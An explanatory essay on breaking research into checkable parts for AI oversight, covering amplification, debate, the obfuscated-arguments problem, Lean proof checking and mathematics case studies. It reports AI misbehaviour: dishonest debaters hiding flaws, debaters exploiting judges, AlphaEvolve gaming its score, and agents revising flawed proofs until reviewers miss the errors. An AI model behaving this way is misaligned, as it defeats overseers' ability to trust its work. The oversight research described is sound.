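In 2016 Christiano described an arrangement he called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's earlier proposal, has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine himself. So when Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. In the usual version, each copy works for a short time, perhaps an hour, and knows little beyond the question it received.

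Suppose the battery researcher takes Hugh's place and wants to know which of two additives to test first. Her question might divide like this:

```
Which additive should we test first, X or Y?
├─ Which one protects the electrode better?
│  ├─ How much solvent does a cell lose with X?
│  └─ How much solvent does a cell lose with Y?
└─ Is either one dangerous if a cell overheats?
   ├─ What gas does X give off?
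   └─ What gas does Y give off?
```

The four copies at the bottom look up measurements. They find that a cell loses 2% of its solvent per 100 charges with X and 3% with Y, and that X gives off a toxic gas when hot but Y doesn't. From these, one of the two copies in the middle concludes that X protects better, and the other that X is dangerous. The researcher at the top reads those two answers and chooses Y. The work took seven people, counting her, and nobody read all of it. If everyone above the bottom level asks two questions, a tree with d levels below the top needs 2^(d+1) − 1 people, which is 7 for two levels and about two million for twenty.

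No laboratory can employ two million people to answer a question, so Christiano proposed training a model to do what the tree would do. He called the method iterated amplification. In AXRP (2021), an episode of Filan's podcast, the AI researcher Beth Barnes explained it roughly as follows:

1. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes on a larger task and passes parts of it to that model.
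3. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. It now imitates a tree two levels deep.
4. The second model becomes the helper, and the process repeats until one model imitates a very large tree.

The appeal is that a human, or a close imitation of one, makes every decision in the tree, and each decision is small enough to inspect. But the trained model gives its answer directly, so anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning has to unfold the tree again. Christiano didn't know whether HCH would be as capable as the AI inside it, or whether its answers would still reflect Hugh's judgement. A more cautious Hugh would probably make the system safer but less capable.

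### Ten minutes each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested decomposition with people. From September to November 2018, it had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. A puzzle would have taken one programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer instead had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then passed them to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. One puzzle passed through 41 people without being solved, probably in part because a single wrong line of code was hard to find in ten minutes.

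The relay was an exploratory trial with inexperienced players, and Ought didn't rigorously compare it with working alone. One player remembered spending whole turns just reading the notes. He made the most progress when someone before him had divided the problem well enough to leave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

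In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments rather than solve problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

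The main analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging in separate steps let only one false claim through, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances low. Two other choices lowered the bottom row to 59% and 55%. The data also don't establish that the third method is better than the second.

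The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under one pass mark, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument was for the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims, that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, were true. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

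Other steps went wrong because the judges lacked context. A review called some activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made it plausible that they were high-school students. A reader of the whole review could tell from scattered remarks that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the judge of a single step couldn't see those remarks.

### Finding the division

Wentworth, whose list of cancer cures came up earlier, thinks the hard part is finding a good way to divide a problem. He argued in 2022 that assembly lines and competitive markets show people can divide some problems very well, but that somebody first had to discover where to divide them, and nobody has a general method for doing so. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law would write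 alone. He added that decomposition can keep powerful AI safe only if nearly every part of the problem can be divided further, and that one part that can't be divided can spoil the result.

An engineer who agreed with him described designing devices in teams of about ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. Similarly, the best fix for a swelling battery may be a change to the charger's software. A chemist who is asked only "Which salt reduces swelling?" won't find that fix, however well she answers.

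One AI researcher replied that copies of an AI, unlike employees, would share a goal and so wouldn't compete for credit or promotion. Developers who found a good way for the copies to cooperate could also give it to every copy with no extra effort, whereas a company has to train each new employee. The researcher had also predicted before the relay that ten minutes would be too short, and thought thirty would have gone much better.

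Wentworth accepted the point about shared training, and said people should therefore test it first. He gave less weight to the shared goal, since people who want the same thing still have trouble finding out what the others know. He also saw a danger that grows with the size of the tree. A copy near the bottom might ignore its question and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, every level will pass it up, whether or not it is true, and a tree of two million copies has many chances to produce such a message.

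The relay can't settle this question, because its participants were strangers who hadn't practised together. Wentworth was more hopeful about mathematics, and about trees whose members could run experiments. That gives some reason for hope in a battery laboratory, where a failed cell can show that a persuasive answer is wrong.

### Services for hire

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different division in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected people to meet most of their needs with many separate AI services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One might search the literature, another design a component, and another look for faults in the design. Some services would help build new ones, so AI could keep improving without anyone building a single agent to do everything. People would choose which services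 to use, compare rival proposals, and decide which to carry out.

In this arrangement, the battery researcher can order recipes from two competing services and hire a third to search them for dangers, without having to break the problem into one-hour questions. Because the third service gains nothing when she accepts a recipe, it has less reason to avoid mentioning the toxic gas.

But a service that designs a complete electrolyte still searches through a large number of plans, so she again has to judge a ranked list, although with better critics. Somebody also has to decide which services to hire and what to ask them. If she gives that job to another service, that service does much of the planning. The services can then work like the actor and critic in *Discovering Agents*, and together pursue a result that none of them pursues alone.

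### A hundred good steps

Even a good division leaves many steps to judge, and small errors add up. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Now suppose a second person checks every step, catches 99% of the errors, and gets them corrected. An error survives in any one step with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the chance that the whole plan is right rises to

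0.9999^100 ≈ 99%.

The gain shrinks if both people miss the same errors, as it does with two reviewers of whole plans. If the second person misses half of the errors the first missed, the chance is only 61%, and if the second misses all of them, it stays at 37%.

| Steps | No second check | Second check catches 99% of errors | Second check catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
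| 100 | 37% | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 0.7% |

Ought's judges shared a blind spot of this kind, because everyone who judged a step saw the same quotations. A fifth judge with those quotations would probably have helped very little, but one who had read the whole review would have helped more.

A plan is also safer if it can tolerate some errors. If the 100-step plan still works with any two steps wrong, its chance of success without a second check is 92% instead of 37%. Laboratories often gain this tolerance by measuring the same thing in several ways. But in a long proof, one false step leaves the conclusion unproved.

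### A flaw nobody can find

AI systems could look for the faulty step in a piece of work so that a human doesn't have to check every step. In a method called debate, one AI gives an answer and another argues against it. Suppose the first AI writes a large change to a program. The second claims that one function returns the wrong value, the first defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version of the library than the one installed. A human can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

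Debate is attractive because people can't always review a complete argument. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI may reach an answer through a short computation that would be far too long to write out in human-readable form. The debaters therefore write out only the part they disagree about. This works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other's argument.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that research often can't be divided into parts a human can judge. They tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

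A battery example shows how such an argument works. An AI wants to defend the false claim that a certain cell won't leak. It offers two subclaims:

1. The pressure in the cell stays below 3 bar.
2. If the pressure stays below 3 bar, the cell won't leak.

Suppose the other AI knows from experience with similar cells that this one will leak. Then one subclaim must be false, but the other AI may have no idea which. If it picks one, the first AI divides that subclaim in the same way. If every claim were divided for ten rounds, the argument would have 1,024 small claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge who examined one claim at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to examine about 920 claims for a 90% chance.

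Barnes and Christiano gave a similar example from arithmetic. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

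Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge who distrusts every argument that keeps splitting like this may reject honest ones too. In two honest arguments about physics, the debaters had written about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. Where they finally disagreed, the honest debater might say that a claim was almost certainly true while the dishonest one put its probability at 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is more than most people can manage. An experienced physicist might sense that an argument was taking a suspicious route but struggle to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

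Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many of them. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind. In the comments, Barnes explained that iterated amplification has the same problem. A tree of subquestions may contain some that the model can't really answer, and nobody can tell it from a good tree without expanding all of it.

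The calculation in the table assumed independent errors, but the errors in an obfuscated argument are not independent. A hundred claims can each be 99% likely to be true while the argument is certainly wrong, because exactly one of the claims is always false.

### Admitting that the flaw is somewhere

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed what the critic has to do. One AI, the prover, divides the claim as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of picking the false one. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that part until one small claim is left for a human to judge. The prover is also rewarded along the way if the estimator's figures for the parts don't fit the estimator's earlier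 figure for the whole.

Suppose a false claim has ten parts, nine true and one false, and neither AI knows which is which. The estimator can say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, and they describe what it actually knows. If the prover picks a part and calls 90% too low, a human will find the part true nine times out of ten, which earns the prover 0.1. The tenth time it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average it earns

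0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them. In the older form of debate, the same trick would have won nine times out of ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to the reward due for its correct answers, without using vastly more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can answer every question in its own tree and its argument is stable.

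Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a number that should be small. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of disappearing, even if the errors arrive together. In a plan where all 100 steps are essential, ρ is 100. With a 1% chance of error per step, the limit is then 100%, so it offers no reassurance at all.

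If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat it by doubting many parts slightly. The method then rejects the claim, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the tree gets deeper. The estimator's work may grow very fast with the number of parts at each split. The bound on that work contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten.

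The proof assumes that the human's verdict at the lowest level is correct, so it doesn't help with a blind spot that all the judges share. It also shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the first version. Three of the six authors found and repaired the error.

Experiments have tried simpler kinds of debate. In the earlier ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say showed some positive signs, language models acted as both debaters and judges. A July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reported that proposals became more accurate but that debaters also exploited the judge. The judge's quality therefore still matters a great deal, even when two AI systems do most of the checking.

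### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has a better remedy for long chains. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the software checks every step equally strictly, whether there are 100 or 100,000. A human doesn't have to judge the steps, but she still has to make sure that the theorem as written in Lean is the one she meant to prove.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, built a system that combines this kind of checking with a proof plan that the user can edit. It works like this:

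1. The mathematician states what she wants to prove.
2. An AI suggests several strategies. She can edit, merge or discard them, and she picks one.
3. The AI divides the strategy into a flowchart of smaller claims, which they call a blueprint.
4. She can open any claim to edit it, ask for an explanation, or have the AI prove it. If a claim is too hard, she can have it divided again.
5. The AI translates each finished claim into Lean, which checks it.

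The system attempted 12 problems that the language model GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. It proved nine on the first pass and a tenth after dividing the difficult claims further. The trial doesn't show how much a mathematician's guidance contributed, because it didn't compare people who edited the blueprint with people who left it alone.

The tenth problem concerned how an integral behaves as a number x grows. All six earlier attempts by three language models had left gaps in the proof, but the formal statement was also flawed. It used one letter for two quantities, and the formula to be proved contained an exponent rounded to 3.98. The exact value may differ by up to 0.001, and an error that large changes the answer by a factor of about 22,000 when x is 10,000. The system instead proved an exact formula and separately proved that the rounded numbers were close. Lean could check both proofs,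 but not whether this was the better statement to prove.

Other results show the same limit. In one test, Lean accepted six of Claude Opus 4.7's files, but three contained no proof, so Zhang and colleagues counted them as failures. The models also attempted two theorems about the accuracy of methods for solving differential equations, and Lean accepted their files in 12 of 20 attempts. Lean's library lacks much of the theory involved, so the successful files often assumed the deepest facts and proved only that the conclusion followed from them. The choice of formal statement also mattered greatly. All six attempts using Claude Opus 4.7's version succeeded, compared with two of eight using GPT-5.4's.

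In battery research, much more of the work resembles choosing the statement. Somebody has to decide whether a cell's "lifetime" ends when it holds 80% of its original charge or when it stops working, whether to measure it in a cool laboratory or a hot car, and whether a longer life is worth a higher price. Choosing the next experiment depends on what the researchers already know, what they can afford, and which surprising results would change their plans. People can divide up the measurements afterwards, but these decisions depend on the whole project, so a person who sees only one part can't judge them well.

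### Who plans when the AI proposes the division?

A researcher who divides the problem herself does the most important part of the planning, even if the assistant solves the parts. If the assistant proposes the division, it decides which questions anyone will ask. Suppose it divides "double the battery's life" into lifetime, cost and supply of materials. A chemist, an accountant and a buyer each judge one part and correctly approve it, but nobody considers toxic gas, because the assistant didn't include it in the division.

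The assistant may also have compared thousands of divisions before showing her one. If its developer trained it to win approval for each part, as in MONA, it might learn to prefer divisions whose parts are easy to approve. The search over plans would then take place in the choice of questions instead of the choice of recipes, and a reviewer who looks at one part at a time can't see it.

She can take back some of this work without solving the parts herself. Before she reads the assistant's division, she can list the parts she thinks the problem has, then ask about any that the assistant left out. Another person can be asked to judge only how the parts fit together, by assuming that every part is right and asking whether the plan could still fail. Ought's judges missed this sort of gap, so that person needs to know the whole project and have permission to say what is missing.

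In *MathCoPilot*, either the mathematician or the AI can plan the proof. A mathematician who rejects the suggested strategies, adds her own claim and redraws the blueprint is planning the proof, even if the AI writes every line of it. If she instead accepts the first strategy and blueprint, she has chosen the theorem but left the planning to the AI. Zhang and colleagues left controlled user studies to future work, so their results don't show which is more common.

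## Who does what when researchers work with AI?

A mathematician can rework an AI's plan for a proof or accept the first one it offers, and the finished proof may look the same either way. To tell who did the planning, a reader has to know how the work went. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published detailed accounts of such work. Five decisions matter most in these accounts: who chose the question, who chose the approach, who had the key idea, who checked the result, and who decided when to stop. Many of the accounts come from the groups that built the AI, and people publish successes more readily than failures.

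### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for how much of a project the AI does by itself. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, uses five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. Consultant | Answers particular questions | Asks and evaluates |
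| 2. Typist | Writes code or text but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3. Collaborator | Carries out a task she describes, running the code and fixing it | Reviews each result and assigns the next task |
| 4. Research associate | Runs one experiment after another under a research plan | Steers and audits |

At level 3, the AI decides how to do a task, then stops and lets the researcher decide what comes next. At level 4, it moves on to the next experiment without waiting for her. A battery researcher working at this level would give the AI her goal, her budget and a list of failed recipes, then check in occasionally. Zimmer and colleagues' longest session lasted more than 20 hours. They warn that the AI may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. They also point out that a researcher can work at different levels on different parts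 of one project.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes six levels of AI scientist, numbered 0 to 5. At level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments, but people fix the question and the range of experiments. The battery laboratory's robot fits this level. At level 4, the system also forms smaller questions of its own within a broad field, and at level 5 it identifies important problems and works on them without human intervention. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, has a scale just for running experiments. At level 3 of that scale, the AI must still refer major failures, budget changes and important interpretations to a human. It doesn't pick the research questions until level 5. Both scales put choosing the question at the top, though their numbering differs.

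These levels measure how little people intervene, not how valuable the result is. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each result by both who did the mathematics and how important it is. The work can be done mainly by people, by people and AI together, or essentially by the AI alone. Importance runs from level 0 (negligible novelty) through level 2 (publishable research) to level 4 (a landmark breakthrough), and the paper places none of its own results above level 2. Rating importance separately is useful because an AI can solve, unaided, a problem that is open only because few people have tried it.

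Although this scheme uses two measures, it can still count a result as essentially autonomous when one mathematician chose the question and others decided whether the answer was right.

### Six parts of one proof

Engineers often treat a material with many tiny, regularly spaced inclusions as if it were uniform. Homogenization theory works out which uniform material to use and how large the error can be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, wanted to prove such a result for an elastic solid that contains a grid of fluid droplets. If ε is the size of one grid cell, their theorem states that

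error ≤ C × ε^(1/2),

where C is a constant. Making the grid 100 times finer therefore cuts the guaranteed error to a tenth.

Their system, AI Mathematician or AIM, consists of several language-model agents. One proposes intermediate claims with proofs, and others check them. AIM treats a proof as wrong if any checker objects. Working alone on this problem, it made useful progress but left a large gap. The mathematicians had noticed that it did better on simpler problems, so they divided this one into six parts:

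1. They separated the large-scale and small-scale behaviour by hand, because AIM kept making mistakes in the algebra.
2. They also derived the equation for the uniform material by hand, because AIM rarely got it right.
3. AIM found suitable theorems for showing that this equation has exactly one solution, and they corrected and completed the details.
4. AIM gave a nearly complete proof of a technical property called ellipticity, which they also proved themselves.
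5. They divided the error estimate further and refined AIM's attempts at it.
6. AIM proved that the solution for a single grid cell is smooth enough, after an expert suggested some tools.

The last part came from a gap in the fifth. AIM had produced a convincing proof of the error estimate, but on a closer reading the mathematicians saw that it relied on the smoothness property without proving it. An expert thought the property was probably true and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The expert then gave AIM the names and definitions of three techniques, without knowing whether any would work. AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory.

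It is hard to say who had the key idea. AIM had stated the smoothness property while working alone, a human noticed that the whole proof depended on it and pointed towards the right theory, and AIM found the argument. The planning is easier to assign, because the mathematicians divided the problem into parts and chose which ones to give AIM. They also did some parts themselves, corrected drafts, and suggested a theory without saying how to apply it. Liu and colleagues tried to intervene as little as possible, so their account is fairly good evidence of what this 2025 system couldn't do alone.

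### A rejected proof worth reading

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of the same name. A coordinating agent asks the mathematician what she wants to prove, then drafts a research question and a list of goals. She can edit the draft, and other agents start work only after she approves it. They pursue the goals in parallel and write reports, which AI reviewers must approve. She can send new instructions at any time, and the system tells her if an agent can't satisfy the reviewers.

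The topologist Marc Lackenby gave an AI system an open problem about finite groups. A group can be defined by a list of rules, and the problem was whether every finite group has a list in which every rule is essential, so that removing any one of them makes the group infinite. The system started one line of work to prove this and another to disprove it. The agent trying to disprove it found lists that didn't have this property, but the same groups might have had other lists that did. An AI reviewer reading the agent's report then noticed a way to prove that every finite group has such a list, and the agent switched to working on that proof.

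A reviewer found a flaw in the resulting proof, so the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway. He thought the strategy was very clever and realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote out the corrected proof, and Lackenby generalized the result and added examples. In a final review, the system found two small problems, which he fixed.

The AI came up with the main idea, but Lackenby had to recognize that the proof was nearly right despite a gap. If he had looked only at the verdict, he would have thrown the proof away. He thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area.

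In another case, the AI changed the question. Gergely Bérczi wanted to prove some conjectures about the coefficients in an expansion. He supplied a note with the background, the known methods and a possible direction he had got from a different AI system. The agent found by computation that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n. It dropped its first strategy and claimed a proof of the corrected version. People were still reviewing that proof when Zheng and colleagues described the case.

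A third user, Semon Rezchikov, got a key lemma from the AI that held up under careful checking. He also valued an approach that failed, because the AI quickly showed him it wouldn't work, and he could easily have spent a week on it. In that case the AI supplied the evidence for stopping, and he made the decision.

These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues report that other users found the system less helpful. They also report that when an agent can't fix a flawed argument, repeated revision can sometimes produce a version whose flaws the AI reviewers no longer detect.

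### Finding out what to ask for

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, searches for good computer programs. Its user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every program. The system uses language models to change the programs, scores the results, and builds on the best ones. This is close to the loop in Karnofsky's pseudocode, except that the list of candidates grows during the search. The evaluation function is the grading rule, and AlphaEvolve can't modify it.

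For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose themselves. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. The research team interviewed them, read their messages and analysed the system's logs. The participants could ask the developers for help, and there was no comparison group, so the study shows how people worked with the system but not whether it made them better mathematicians.

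Participants rarely got the question right the first time. They ran a short experiment, looked at the results, changed the evaluation function, and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking" because people work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their request.

One participant, a mathematician, was looking for the fewest flat cuts that would slice every edge of a shape. The score counted only the number of cuts, so it didn't show how close a failed attempt had come. The mathematician asked about partial scores and suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A developer then proposed a large penalty for missed edges.

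Some invented numbers show why the penalty must be large. Suppose a low score is good, and

score = number of cuts + penalty × share of edges missed.

With a penalty of 10, five cuts that miss 5% of the edges score 5.5, which beats a complete solution with six cuts, which scores 6. With a penalty of 100, the five cuts score 10 and the complete solution wins. The search still ranks missing 5% above missing 50%, which would score 55.

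The search also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". Participants caught such tricks by looking at pictures of the results and checking whether the score was rising for a good reason. Some let a search run longer to see whether a simpler solution would appear, and stopped it when they no longer expected anything useful.

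The mathematicians used the grading rule to steer the work, even though the machine compared all the programs. An AI assistant drafted that rule from their description. One participant deliberately avoided thinking too long about it because correcting the assistant's guess seemed easier. This saves effort, but the guess may also influence what the user ends up wanting. The study didn't compare people who saw a draft first with people who wrote down their aims beforehand.

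### Three loops through a cube

In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one along each axis to the next point, and an arrow that would leave the cube comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each loop has 27 steps. Knuth had solved this case and wanted a method for every larger m.

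Knuth's friend Filip Stappers first found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, which made it likely that a general method existed. He then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words. He told it to record its progress after every program it ran, repeatedly reminded it to do so, and restarted it when it stopped on errors. The coaching Knuth describes in this session was about keeping records and included no mathematical suggestions.

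Claude tried simple formulas and then a brute-force search, but neither worked. On its fifteenth attempt, it grouped the points by the sum of their three coordinates. Random searches found solutions for small cubes, but no general rule. On the thirtieth attempt, it went back to one of those solutions and noticed that, within each group, the choice of arrow depended on just one coordinate. This led to a rule for all three loops about an hour into the session.

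The rule for the first loop is short. It uses the coordinates i, j and k, which each run from 0 to m − 1, and s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m.

- If s = 0, increase i when j = m − 1, and otherwise increase k.
- If s = m − 1, increase k when i = 0, and otherwise increase j.
- For any other s, increase k when i = m − 1, and otherwise increase j.

A coordinate that passes m − 1 returns to 0. With m = 3, we can start at 022. The coordinates add up to 4, so s = 1. Since i isn't 2, the rule increases j, which leads to 002. There s = 2 and i = 0, so the rule increases k, and the loop continues to 000. After 27 steps it is back at 022.

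Claude's program worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers tested it for every odd number up to 101. Testing can't cover every odd m, so Knuth wrote a proof, and Kim Morrison formalized it in Lean. Knuth also worked out that exactly 760 rules of this general kind, including Claude's, are valid for every odd m above 1. He looked at several of the others and found none nicer than Claude's.

For even values of m, Claude got stuck and eventually couldn't run its own programs correctly, so Stappers stopped it. When he tried again later, he suggested a particular solver, which found individual solutions much faster but gave no general construction. Then Ho Boon Suan, another of Knuth's friends, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a construction for even m from 8 upwards. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it, which Ho said he didn't have to edit. All this happened within about a week of Knuth's first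 version of the story.

### When the AI supplies the plan

Stappers had to keep the search going, but Google's research agent Aletheia runs its own loop. One part proposes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. The loop ends when the checker approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a fixed limit.

Feng and colleagues used Aletheia on a problem about eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights but didn't know a general formula for all of them. Aletheia found one with techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field those mathematicians didn't know well. Nobody helped it with the mathematics, but people posed the problem and wrote the final paper. They believed that only a human author can take responsibility for a paper's contents.

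In a second project, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted to extend a result about systems where molecules repel each other. Aletheia gave them a high-level plan with several of the main ideas, and they turned it into a rigorous proof. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found their own proofs.

So the humans carried out a plan that the AI had found, which is the danger described in the relocation argument. But Lee and Seo did much more than the typist who copies a DNA sequence into an email. They could tell whether each step worked, and they replaced the AI's argument when it wasn't good enough.

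The system was less impressive on a large set of problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave it 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Answers correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
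| Answers correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| Answers that were new, at least in part | 4 |

Aletheia's own checker removed most of the failures, which saved people a lot of work, but they still had to read about 15 answers for each one that solved the intended problem. Of the 13 answers that did, four were new solutions, and nine either repeated known solutions or pointed to them in the literature. One problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. None of the four new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself, but people and AI later extended one into a paper together.

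Aletheia did better in February 2026, with newer models, on ten research-level problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Feng and colleagues entered the problems unchanged and ran the system twice, and it answered the same six each time. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one of the two answers. One run produced four acceptable answers and the other five, so someone still had to judge which attempt to trust.

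The mathematician Amir Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recounts a more important case. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Mathematicians had conjectured that for large n the number can't grow much faster than n itself. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets with at least

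n^(1+ε) pairs

for some fixed ε above zero. Human mathematicians then checked the argument, worked through it and presented it. An AI can therefore supply the central idea for a problem that had been open for 80 years.

### Six days to write a paper

In mathematics, a solver usually knows what would count as an answer, but in much other research someone must also decide what evidence would settle the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of research using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. The researchers who had written the two papers wrote out the questions without hinting at an approach,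 and later graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the work began, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the researchers' question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

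The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' first ideas, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change from inside the model and concluded that none could work, which its reviewer called a huge leap.

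The agents received good criticism but made poor use of it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't redesign the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable writing. These interventions included no instructions about what to investigate. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had similar problems.

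This is a small test. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at AI companies is this open-ended, since some of it involves improving a score that somebody else has already defined.

### Sharing the credit for an enzyme

Credit can be disputed even when everyone agrees that an AI contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times reported this in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

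Both statements could be true, since Claude may have added something new to what the group already knew. To judge how much it added, one would need to know what the researchers told it, what it proposed, and whether they had already considered the same idea. Four years of findings might have contained most of the discovery or only clues to it.

### Who leads research at the AI companies

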